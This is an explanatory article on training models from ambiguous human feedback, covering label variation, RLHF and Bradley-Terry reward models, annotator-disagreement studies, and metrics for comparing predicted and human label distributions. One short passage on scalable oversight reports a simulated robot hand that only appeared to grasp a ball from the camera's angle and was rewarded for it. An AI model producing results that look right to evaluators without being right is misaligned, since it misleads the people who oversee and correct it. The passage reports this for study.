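# Learning from ambiguous human feedback: models that represent several plausible targets

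## Labels as samples from a range of acceptable answers

Learning from ambiguous human feedback is the machine learning problem of training a model on people's judgments when people answer the same question differently and more than one answer may be acceptable. The judgments can be categories (is this comment offensive?), numbers (how good is this reply?), demonstrations of a task, or choices between two alternatives. Most training methods use one answer per question, so developers take a majority vote or an average, or ask only one person. Other methods keep several answers and train the model to represent them all.

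Suppose ten people rate a chatbot reply from 0 (useless) to 4 (excellent), and five give it 0 while five give it 4. The average is 2, a rating nobody gave. If all ten gave another reply a 2, its average would also be 2, and a model that learns from averages would get the same number for both replies. Anyone trying to improve the chatbot would want to tell the two cases apart, because a reply that everyone finds middling needs different work from one that half the readers find excellent and the other half find useless.

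### What a label is

In supervised learning, a model receives many pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and adjusts its parameters until its outputs come close to the labels. The "supervision" is the work of the people who usually have to supply the labels, according to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). A loss function measures how far one output is from one label, and training reduces the average loss over the dataset. The target is the value the model should output for a given input.

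Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, start from a task with unusually good labels. The input $x$ is a set of readings from a particle detector, and the label $y$ records whether an electron or a proton caused them. The readings come from a simulator, so their true source is known. The theory still treats the pairs as draws from a probability distribution $p(x, y)$, rather than assuming that each $x$ has one correct $y$, because both particles might leave much the same readings. This distribution is the product of $p(x)$, how often each input occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$, how likely each label is for a given input.

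When labels come from people rather than a simulator, drawing from $p(y \mid x)$ means picking an annotator at random from the pool, showing them $x$, and recording their answer. If the pool resembles the ten raters, 0 and 4 each have a probability of one half. A dataset with one rating per reply will then contain either a 0 or a 4 for this reply, depending on which annotator rated it, and it would be a mistake to treat either number as the truth about the reply.

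*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) treats every label this way, as one outcome of a random variable, and then distinguishes labels by their form. A hard label is a single category or number. A soft label, or label distribution, gives the share of annotators who chose each answer; for the ten raters, it is 50% for 0 and 50% for 4. A label can also be a distribution over possible shares, which makes sense if ten people give only a rough estimate of the share in the wider population. Gruber and colleagues consider this last form the least studied.

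A mode is a peak of a distribution, a value more probable than the values around it. A distribution with several modes is multimodal, like that of the ten ratings, which has modes at 0 and 4. (The AI industry also uses "multimodal" in an unrelated sense, for systems that handle images as well as text.) A hard label represents a multimodal distribution poorly, because the average can fall between the peaks, at a rating nobody gave, and a majority vote keeps only one peak. The ten raters' vote is a tie, so an eleventh rater would decide whether the reply goes into the dataset as useless or as excellent.

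Taking a vote or an average removes the information before training. Some loss functions remove it during training. With squared error, for example, the best possible output for each input is the average of its labels, as Duarte and colleagues derive. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for categories, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed label. This steers the output towards $p(y \mid x)$, even if each input has only one person's label. But a classifier then commonly reports only its most probable category, which discards the minority answer.

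### Four things that look alike in the data

Answers to the same input may vary, or a model may spread its probability over several answers, for any of four different reasons.

The input may be ambiguous. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage could be the one that talks. A careful reader could choose either reading, and could choose the other a week later. Chew and colleagues also imagine two annotators who must decide whether the remark "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive. Without context, it might be sincere or sarcastic. Both annotators answer differently when asked again, and neither can defend their earlier answers.

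People may also apply different standards to an input they all understand. In a companion illustration, one annotator finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times, the other finds it inoffensive both times, and both stand by their judgments on review. This is more likely when a key word in the instructions is vague. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Such differences could split the ten raters evenly. For example, a brisk pep talk for someone panicking about a presentation might get a 4 from raters who want something to act on and a 0 from those who want sympathy.

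Some labels are annotation errors, which the annotator would withdraw on reflection. For example, someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is might mark that statement "false" because they are tired. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults among the causes.

Finally, the model may have had too little training data. A classifier trained on only twelve examples of sarcasm may give "offensive" a probability of 50% for a sarcastic remark that every human reader would find offensive. That 50% reflects model uncertainty, not disagreement among readers.

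Nobody can tell these apart from one label per input. Asking the same people twice helps considerably, because they tend to repeat answers that reflect a standard and usually don't repeat slips. But this doesn't catch consistent errors. Chew and colleagues describe an annotator who believes that sarcasm is offensive but reliably fails to notice it. That person gives the same wrong answer every time, so the answers alone can't distinguish the error from a standard. Catching such errors requires knowing the annotators' reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label and later judge whether the pairs of labels and explanations were valid. The paper treats a label as an error when the reason for it is invalid, regardless of how many people chose it.

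"Disagreement" is a convenient word for different answers from different people, whatever the cause. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" when the answers are plausible, because "disagreement" implies that they cannot all be right. Sometimes they can, as when one person labels a photo of a dog on a sofa "dog" and another labels it "sofa".

### Why more examples shrink only the model's own uncertainty

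If we asked a thousand people from the same pool instead of the original ten raters, the standard error of the estimated share who give a 4 would fall from about 16 percentage points to about 1.6. This uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data reduces it. The ratings themselves would remain as far apart as before, with about half at 0, half at 4, and a standard deviation of about 2 points on the scale.

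The same holds for a model that learns from many similar replies. *JUCAL* (2026) states that a model that had learned $p(y \mid x)$ perfectly would have no model uncertainty left about $x$, even if several answers kept a sizeable probability. The literature calls model uncertainty "epistemic" and the remaining spread across answers "aleatoric".

Annotation error is part of the spread in labels that more labels of the same quality would not remove. If one label in twenty is a slip, then one in twenty of the next million labels will be a slip too. Random slips cancel to some extent in an average or a vote, but a model that matches the distribution of the labels will reproduce them at the same rate. Better instructions or a working interface would lower that rate.

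The spread that more examples can't remove is "irreducible" only for a given choice of what $x$ contains. Ratings that look random given only the reply might be quite predictable given the reply and the rater, and *JUCAL* notes that measuring additional features can reduce the spread.

The other complication is that more data does not always reduce a model's uncertainty, even when the uncertainty comes from the model's own ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition, which relies on uncertainty shrinking with more data, fails in a simple construction. All the training inputs are of one type, and their labels are fair coin flips. The model then has to predict the label of an input of another type, where a hidden bit completely determines the answer. A million more examples of the first type leave the prediction at 50%, but a single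 example of the second type settles it. This is a practical concern for human feedback, because a company can keep collecting English ratings of programming answers without learning how people in Lisbon respond to a joke. It is safer to say that model uncertainty shrinks with examples relevant to the question, while disagreement among people need not shrink with any number of them.

### From people's choices to a trained chatbot

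Much of the interest in ambiguous feedback now comes from language models, where human judgments shape how a chatbot answers. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, divides it into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. They collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number for how good the answer is.
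3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The model that does the answering is called the policy, to keep it apart from the reward model that does the scoring.

The loop predates chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. They used comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some of the tasks. Comparisons are still the common practice, according to Lambert, although developers also collect ratings on scales much like the one in the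 ten-rater example. Some then turn the ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two are connected. Almost everyone uses a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the answers $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

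$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

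The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. With a gap of 1 between the scores, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss. If 73% of people prefer $A$ to $B$, the average loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of 1, so the formula already treats each choice as a sample and allows for people choosing differently. It does not record why they chose differently. To account for slips, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability below 95% however large the gap. They made no similar allowance for people who want different things.

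Once the reward model is trained, the policy trains on its score alone, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also describes direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the preference pairs, but makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a growing share of training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. The question of whose judgment to use mostly doesn't arise for those tasks, but it does for tone, advice, humour and anything else that can't be checked this way.

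The RLHF pipeline often reduces feedback to one target before any training. Some early projects had people mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer won. Major public preference datasets either have a single annotator or store one consensus label, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. Ghafouri and colleagues say this is harmless only if people share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable, and the interface captures those views without distortion. They think many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer plausibly meet these conditions, and in such cases pooling the judgments recovers what people think. Pooling loses the disagreement among the ten raters, however. If their reply is compared with one that all ten would rate 2, five will choose it and five will reject it. The scores that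 best fit this result are equal, as they would be for two replies that nobody could tell apart.

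## Why people label the same input differently

Split votes like the ten raters' are common in the data that chatbots learn from. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual judgments behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compare each pair of replies to a prompt. In HelpSteer2, three to five people score each reply for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the gap between two replies' scores counts as a preference. The paper calls a pair divergent if the annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The original HelpSteer2 release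 left out items with high disagreement, so people who trained models on it saw less disagreement than the annotators had expressed.

### What divides the judges of chatbot replies

Zhang and colleagues read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair can have several causes, so their shares add up to more than 100%.

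| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other imitates a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings, for two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
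| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting or listing ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
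| Errors in a reply | Mistakes in an answer about a mathematical algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers mistakes by the chatbot, not annotation errors. One annotator may miss an invented fact that another catches, or both may notice it but disagree about how much it matters.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. Their coding supports this only partly, because the researchers, not the annotators, assigned the causes. If annotators disagree about whether a long reply is better than a short one, length is a sensible explanation. But someone who clicked at random would have left the same data, and the list of causes doesn't include carelessness.

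### Ambiguous sentences and images

Researchers can test whether careless mistakes could explain a disagreement by asking many more people and checking how careful they are. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) did this in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items in a dataset they called ChaosNLI. In natural language inference, annotators read a short text and decide whether a statement follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises. For the statement that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute", 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

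Workers had to get five easy items right before they could start, and about 40% of those who tried the entailment task failed. After that, roughly one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and Nie and colleagues blocked anyone whose accuracy fell below 75%. The remaining workers got about 92% of the checks right. An 8% error rate can't turn a clear answer into a 50–50 split among a hundred people, but it could explain a small minority. For example, given a woman on a bench wearing headphones, 93 people labeled the statement that she is listening to music as neutral and 7 labeled it as entailment. We can't tell from the counts whether those seven made a mistake or think that wearing headphones is enough to show she is listening to music.

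In the older dataset that this item comes from, five annotators had voted three to two for entailment, but only 7 of the 100 later annotators chose that label. Nie and colleagues picked such items from two older datasets, choosing those on which only three of five annotators had agreed. The larger vote changed the majority label for 25% of the items picked from one dataset and 32% of those from the other. The changed items make up only about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from. In a third part of ChaosNLI, annotators chose which of two explanations better connects two events. Nie and colleagues did not select these items for disagreement, and the votes on them tended to be either close to unanimous or heavily split.

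Images can be ambiguous too, as when a small blurred animal could be a cat or a dog. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected human label distributions for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories, and trained classifiers on those distributions. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that over 80% of the images in the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, have a label-uncertainty score below 0.1, which suggests that the original single label mostly represents people's answers well.

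Giving people more information doesn't necessarily make them agree. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 statements, which five people judged first against a photo's caption and later against the photo itself. Disagreement fell for 63 statements and rose for 85, with no clear change on average. A photo can settle what a caption leaves out, but it also gives people more to interpret. The statements were not a random sample (all had originally been "neutral"), so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Most people were fairly sure of their answers even when the five split three to two, with an average confidence of about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous.

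Annotators may disagree more about sentences with words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only" because they lose track of how these words change what follows from a sentence. For example, "some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "no dogs bark" doesn't imply that no animals bark. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) examined 3,113 ChaosNLI items and found slightly more disagreement about those with such words, though mistakes by the program that tagged the sentences could account for most of the difference.

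Logical structure explained very little of the disagreement on single items. Sorting statements into four classes by their logical words accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in disagreement, and a model with twenty such features reached 5% on items it had not seen. Given one item from the more disputed half and one from the less disputed half, a classifier ranked them correctly 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Choi also found no detectable difference in the reasons that annotators gave. One text without any of the tricky words says that tourist information offices "can be very helpful". When asked whether it follows that some are very unhelpful, 25 people chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Choi suspects that world knowledge and unstated implications matter more. However, ChaosNLI's low-agreement items are a hard test, because they differ less in how disputed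 they are than ordinary items would.

### Who judges, and what they can see

Some disagreements follow group lines. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 poll of young Malaysians about the country's privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% wanted to keep the privileges and 48% wanted equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep them, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. If a chatbot reply took a side, labelers drawn from the whole country might therefore split almost evenly over it, while either group alone might show a clear majority.

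A majority vote can then reflect some groups better than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Diaz, 2021) compared individual annotators' labels with the majority label on eight tasks from three datasets. On many of the tasks, a sizeable proportion of annotators agreed very little with the majority (scores of 0 to 0.4). On some tasks, the scores also varied significantly between sociodemographic groups. Carelessness could explain a single low score, but it is a less natural explanation for differences between groups. Group differences can also combine with ambiguity. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that people from different groups may systematically read the same ambiguous text differently.

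Evaluators who want the same thing may also disagree about what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, and evaluators gave it positive feedback. If half of them had noticed the gap, their labels would have conflicted even though they all wanted the ball grasped. The labels would have been unanimous but wrong if nobody had noticed. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluator believed, so that approval of the apparent grasp counts as approval of grasping.

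### Separating slips from considered answers

Carelessness is easiest to see when the same person rates the same input twice. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who twice rated a chatbot reply that merely repeated the prompt, giving it 47 out of 100 one time and 1 the other. The annotator probably didn't read the reply carefully when giving it 47.

VariErr NLI, a dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, gives an idea of how much disagreement consists of labelling errors. Four people labelled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. Two months later, according to Chew and colleagues, the same four judged the pooled labels and explanations under blinded conditions. Choi later counted the errors in almost all of these items and found that, of the 333 with more than one label, 117 had at least one label that failed the second round, while in the other 65% every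 label passed.

In this sample, most of the disagreement was between answers with valid reasons, but a method that kept every label would also have kept a fair number of errors. These errors were hard to filter out automatically when the dataset appeared. GPT-4 was the best at finding them of the systems Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried, but it did worse than people.

### Disagreement depends on the attribute judged

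None of these studies ran a VariErr-style second round on HelpSteer2 or MultiPref, but both datasets record judgments of several attributes, so disagreement can be compared across them. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports how far apart annotators were on each attribute. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, 43.49% of replies had ratings at least 2 points apart, and 24.34% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, judges preferred opposite replies overall in 45.64% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues' figure is lower, at 39%, probably because they left out pairs with only slight preferences. Judgments of harmlessness, however, were fully consistent for 87.11% of MultiPref items.

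The 45.64% is weaker evidence of differing preferences than it seems. Suppose every pair had a clear winner and each of the four judges independently picked the wrong reply 10% of the time. All four would agree on about 66% of pairs, so judges would be on opposite sides in the other 34% even though they all wanted the same thing. But if independent mistakes caused all the inconsistency in the harmlessness figure, the error rate would be only about 3.4% per judge, which would put judges on opposite sides in about 13% of pairs. Carelessness could explain the 45.64% only if people were much more careless about overall quality than about harm.

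Harmlessness may be easier to label consistently because most ordinary prompts give a chatbot little opportunity to do harm, so "no difference" will often be the obvious answer. This consistency doesn't mean that people agree about safety when it does come up. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of MultiPref pairs with divergent labels, differences between two refusals were among the more common causes of disagreement.

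How much people disagree depends on the attribute they are rating, but one can't predict the amount from how subjective the attribute sounds. Wang and colleagues say that disagreement is more pronounced on subjective attributes, yet in their own HelpSteer2 data, 41.99% of replies had correctness ratings at least 2 points apart and 24.24% had both low and high ratings, almost the same as for helpfulness. Correctness sounds objective, but errors can be hard to spot and people weigh them differently. Gruber and colleagues warn of circular reasoning in which people take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, and then take the subjectivity as a reason to treat the disagreement as legitimate.

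### When several answers are acceptable

Annotators can also disagree because both replies are fine and they have to pick one. Chua and colleagues instead asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three replies to a locally relevant prompt was acceptable. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority, so keeping only the winner would have discarded a reply with majority support. For example, a question about Malaysia's independence can be correctly answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

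The 79% figure doesn't by itself show that the discarded replies represent distinct local perspectives. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies accepted by a majority. The figure therefore follows from participants being fairly easy to satisfy. The instructions told them that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged them to accept more. Their written reasons are better evidence of distinct perspectives. For instance, some accepted a reply about a village proverb because it treated the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

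Still, the study illustrates how a comparison could exaggerate conflict. Two people who find both replies acceptable may choose different ones for trivial reasons, and their choices will look like opposed preferences. One forced choice per person can't distinguish this from a real conflict, although asking the same people again might.

### Answers that express no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the annotator may have had no preference to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. These answers are called non-attitudes. One annotator rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

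Other preferences are constructed on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. One person rated the same chatbot answer, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer can reasonably seem balanced or evasive. Wording also affects ratings. Another annotator rated the harmfulness of two requests for help with running a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, giving one 100 and the other 0, although the researchers considered the requests equivalent. On the three pairs of prompts that they treated as equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

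To estimate how common each problem is, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone had rated the same content twice and given scores at least 15 points apart. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of measurement and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 cases were already known to be inconsistent, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate for all feedback. The classification also depends heavily on the content. They classified every inconsistency about generic content, such as a greeting, as a non-attitude, although boredom could produce the same ratings. They respond to the objection that annotators were inattentive by pointing out that inconsistencies persist among those who pass attention checks.

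The inconsistencies also don't simply cancel out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be an artefact, because removing any group of annotators will change some close votes, and a person who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

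This is a good argument against keeping every answer uncritically, because a model trained to match the ratings of "Hello" would learn a spread that has nothing to do with anyone's values. It is a much weaker argument for going back to a single target, because an average or a majority vote uses the same unstable answers and hides the instability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on, and they recommend methods that preserve disagreement for answers that pass their consistency tests.

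VariErr suggests that much disagreement would remain if annotators revisited their labels, at least for sentence judgments with written reasons. This is much less certain for chatbot preferences, because annotators rarely see the same reply twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items. If one person's two ratings of a reply usually differ as much as two people's ratings do, there is little disagreement between people to preserve. If each person stays close to their earlier rating while the group remains split, a single target would discard real disagreement.

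## Scoring a prediction against many people's labels

Suppose six of ten people find a comment offensive and four don't. One model gives "offensive" a probability of 60% and another gives it 99%. Accuracy against the majority vote depends only on whether a model's most probable answer is also the most common human answer. Both models are therefore scored as correct, although only the first represents the disagreement.

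Accuracy can also miss differences between trained models. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of classifiers, one on majority votes and the other on label distributions. Both reached 52% accuracy on a politeness dataset and about 78% on a set of hard photos, but the classifier trained on distributions came clearly closer to the spread of people's answers on both. On ChaosNLI it was also 3.5 points more accurate, so accuracy sometimes reflects the difference, but not reliably.

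### Distances between distributions

Let $p_c$ be the share of people who chose answer $c$, and $q_c$ the probability that the model gave it. Cross-entropy against the label distribution averages the usual penalty over all the people who answered:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \ln q_c.$$

For the comment, the 60% prediction scores 0.67. The 99% prediction scores 1.85, because four of the ten people chose an answer to which the model gave only 1%. Lower is better, but 0.67 is the best possible score on this comment, whereas a perfect prediction for a unanimous one would score 0. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence corrects for this by subtracting the entropy of the labels, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which measures how spread out people's answers are:

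$$D(p \,\|\, q) = H(p,q) - H(p) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The two predictions now score 0 and 1.18.

The order of $p$ and $q$ matters. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose. The reverse, $D(q\,\|\,p)$, favours a single peak only when the model can't represent the whole distribution. If people split 60–30–10, putting everything on the most common answer gives a reverse divergence of 0.51, while an exact match gives 0. Singh and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue for $D(p\,\|\,q)$ on the grounds that the reverse is lowest for the one-answer prediction.

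Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$. It equals $\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m)$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change its value, which never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The 99% prediction scores 0.14.

All of these measures treat the answers as unordered categories, so a rating of 4 is no further from 0 than a rating of 1 is. Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It is the smallest average distance by which one has to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. Here are five predictions for the ten raters' even split between 0 and 4:

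| Prediction | Error of the average | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half say 0, half say 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone says 2 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 | 2 |
| Everyone says 0 | 2 | infinite | 0.22 | 2 |
| Half say 1, half say 3 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 |
| 20% for each rating | 0 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.8 |

Suppose half of the people rate an item 0 and the other half rate it 4. The prediction "everyone says 2" gets the average right, but it has the worst possible Jensen-Shannon score because nobody gave a 2. Its Wasserstein distance is 2 because all of the probability has to move two points. "Everyone says 0" has the same distance, since half of the probability has to move four points, so Wasserstein distance doesn't distinguish a prediction that matches one group from one that matches neither. Jensen-Shannon divergence does, but it scores "half 1, half 3" as badly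 as "everyone says 2", even though "half 1, half 3" is nearly right. It seems sensible to report both measures.

The last row scores surprisingly well for a prediction that ignores the reply. Vagueness hurts the score more on unanimous items, but it can still improve a model's average. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* with label smoothing, which takes a fixed share of each majority label's probability and spreads it evenly over all the answers. Smoothing gives the model no information about which items people dispute, but it still lowered the KL divergence on ChaosNLI from 0.226 to 0.175, more than halfway to the 0.136 of a model trained on the votes of a hundred people.

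Entropy correlation is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of people's labels. It is high if the model is least certain where people disagree most. Kohli found values of about 0.45 to 0.49 at every strength of smoothing, no better than with plain majority labels, and 0.64 with the full label distributions. But entropy correlation can't replace the distances between predicted and human label distributions, because swapping the model's probabilities for the majority and minority answers on every item would leave its entropies unchanged.

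### Scoring a set of guesses

Some models output $K$ complete guesses instead of a probability for each answer. Best-of-$K$ scoring counts only the error of the guess closest to the observed label. The ten raters each gave a label of 0 or 4, so the guesses 0 and 4 have a best-of-2 error of zero whichever rater's label is in the test set, while guessing 2 twice has an error of 2.

Best-of-$K$ error does not penalize bad guesses. A model that always guesses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a best-of-5 error of zero on every reply without using any of the text. On a scale from 0 to 100, if a model always makes ten guesses at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, the nearest is never more than 5 points off. More guesses also improve the score automatically, so comparisons are fair only at the same $K$.

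A second measure has to penalize the other guesses. If each item has many labels, this can be the average distance from each guess to the nearest label, which is 0.8 for the five scattered guesses and 0 for the guesses 0 and 4. With only one label per item, this measure would count a good guess for the other camp as an error. In that case, the model can attach a probability to each guess, and cross-entropy can score those probabilities. Five guesses at 20% each have a loss of 1.61 whatever the rating, while two guesses at 50% each have a loss of 0.69 for either camp.

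### What three to five labels can show

These measures compare the model with only a sample of people. If a share $s$ of the whole pool would choose an answer, the standard error of the share among $n$ annotators is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. For $s = 0.6$, this error is 0.22 with five annotators and 0.05 with a hundred.

Most benchmarks collect three to five labels per item, according to Kohli. If people split 60–40 on an item, a majority vote over five labels gives the minority answer 32% of the time, and three annotators all agree 28% of the time, which makes the item look undisputed. Kohli found that entropies computed from three labels had a correlation of only 0.44 with those computed from a hundred. A model that perfectly reproduced the hundred-person distributions would therefore have an entropy correlation of about 0.44 on a test set with three labels per item.

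Testing on more items helps only with some measures. As in training, cross-entropy favours the true distribution even with one label per item, given enough items. Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, can favour a wrong distribution however many items are tested. Suppose 90% of people would give one answer and each item has five labels. The correct prediction of 90–10 has an average distance of 0.24 from the observed shares, while a prediction of 100–0 scores better, at 0.20, because all five annotators usually agree.

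When Kohli reduced the number of training labels per item from a hundred to three, the model kept 81% of its improvement over majority-vote training in KL divergence and 51% of its improvement in entropy correlation. With twenty labels, it kept 94% and 89%. The test items had a hundred labels throughout, so these results are evidence for using fewer labels in training but not in testing. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore collect a few labels for most items and many for a small test set.

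### Calibration to a majority that doesn't speak for everyone

A classifier is calibrated in the usual sense if it is right 90% of the time when it gives its top answer a probability of 90%, and likewise for other probabilities. "Right" normally means matching the majority vote. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

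In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) point out that measuring expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority label makes a perfect model of people's answers look badly calibrated. If people split 60–40 on every item and the model predicts exactly that, its confidence is 60%, but its top answer matches the majority every time. Its ECE is therefore 0.40, and the only way to lower it is to predict less disagreement than there is. On part of ChaosNLI, Baan and colleagues treated the actual distribution of the hundred annotators' labels as predictions and got an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier, had a lower ECE of 0.14.

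They also tried temperature scaling, a popular fix that divides a model's raw scores by one number to make its probabilities less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between the model's predictions and people's label distributions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling led to fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly exact ones.

Baan and colleagues propose checking, for each item, whether the model's entropy matches people's, whether it ranks the answers in the same order of popularity, and how large the total variation distance (half the Manhattan distance) is between the two distributions. To see what a good result would look like, they used 20 of the hundred votes on each item to predict all hundred. RoBERTa's errors were far larger, with or without temperature scaling. They describe total variation distance as a proper scoring rule, meaning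 that an honest prediction has the best expected score. This is true if the reference is the population's exact shares, but the 90–10 example shows that it is false if the reference is five votes.

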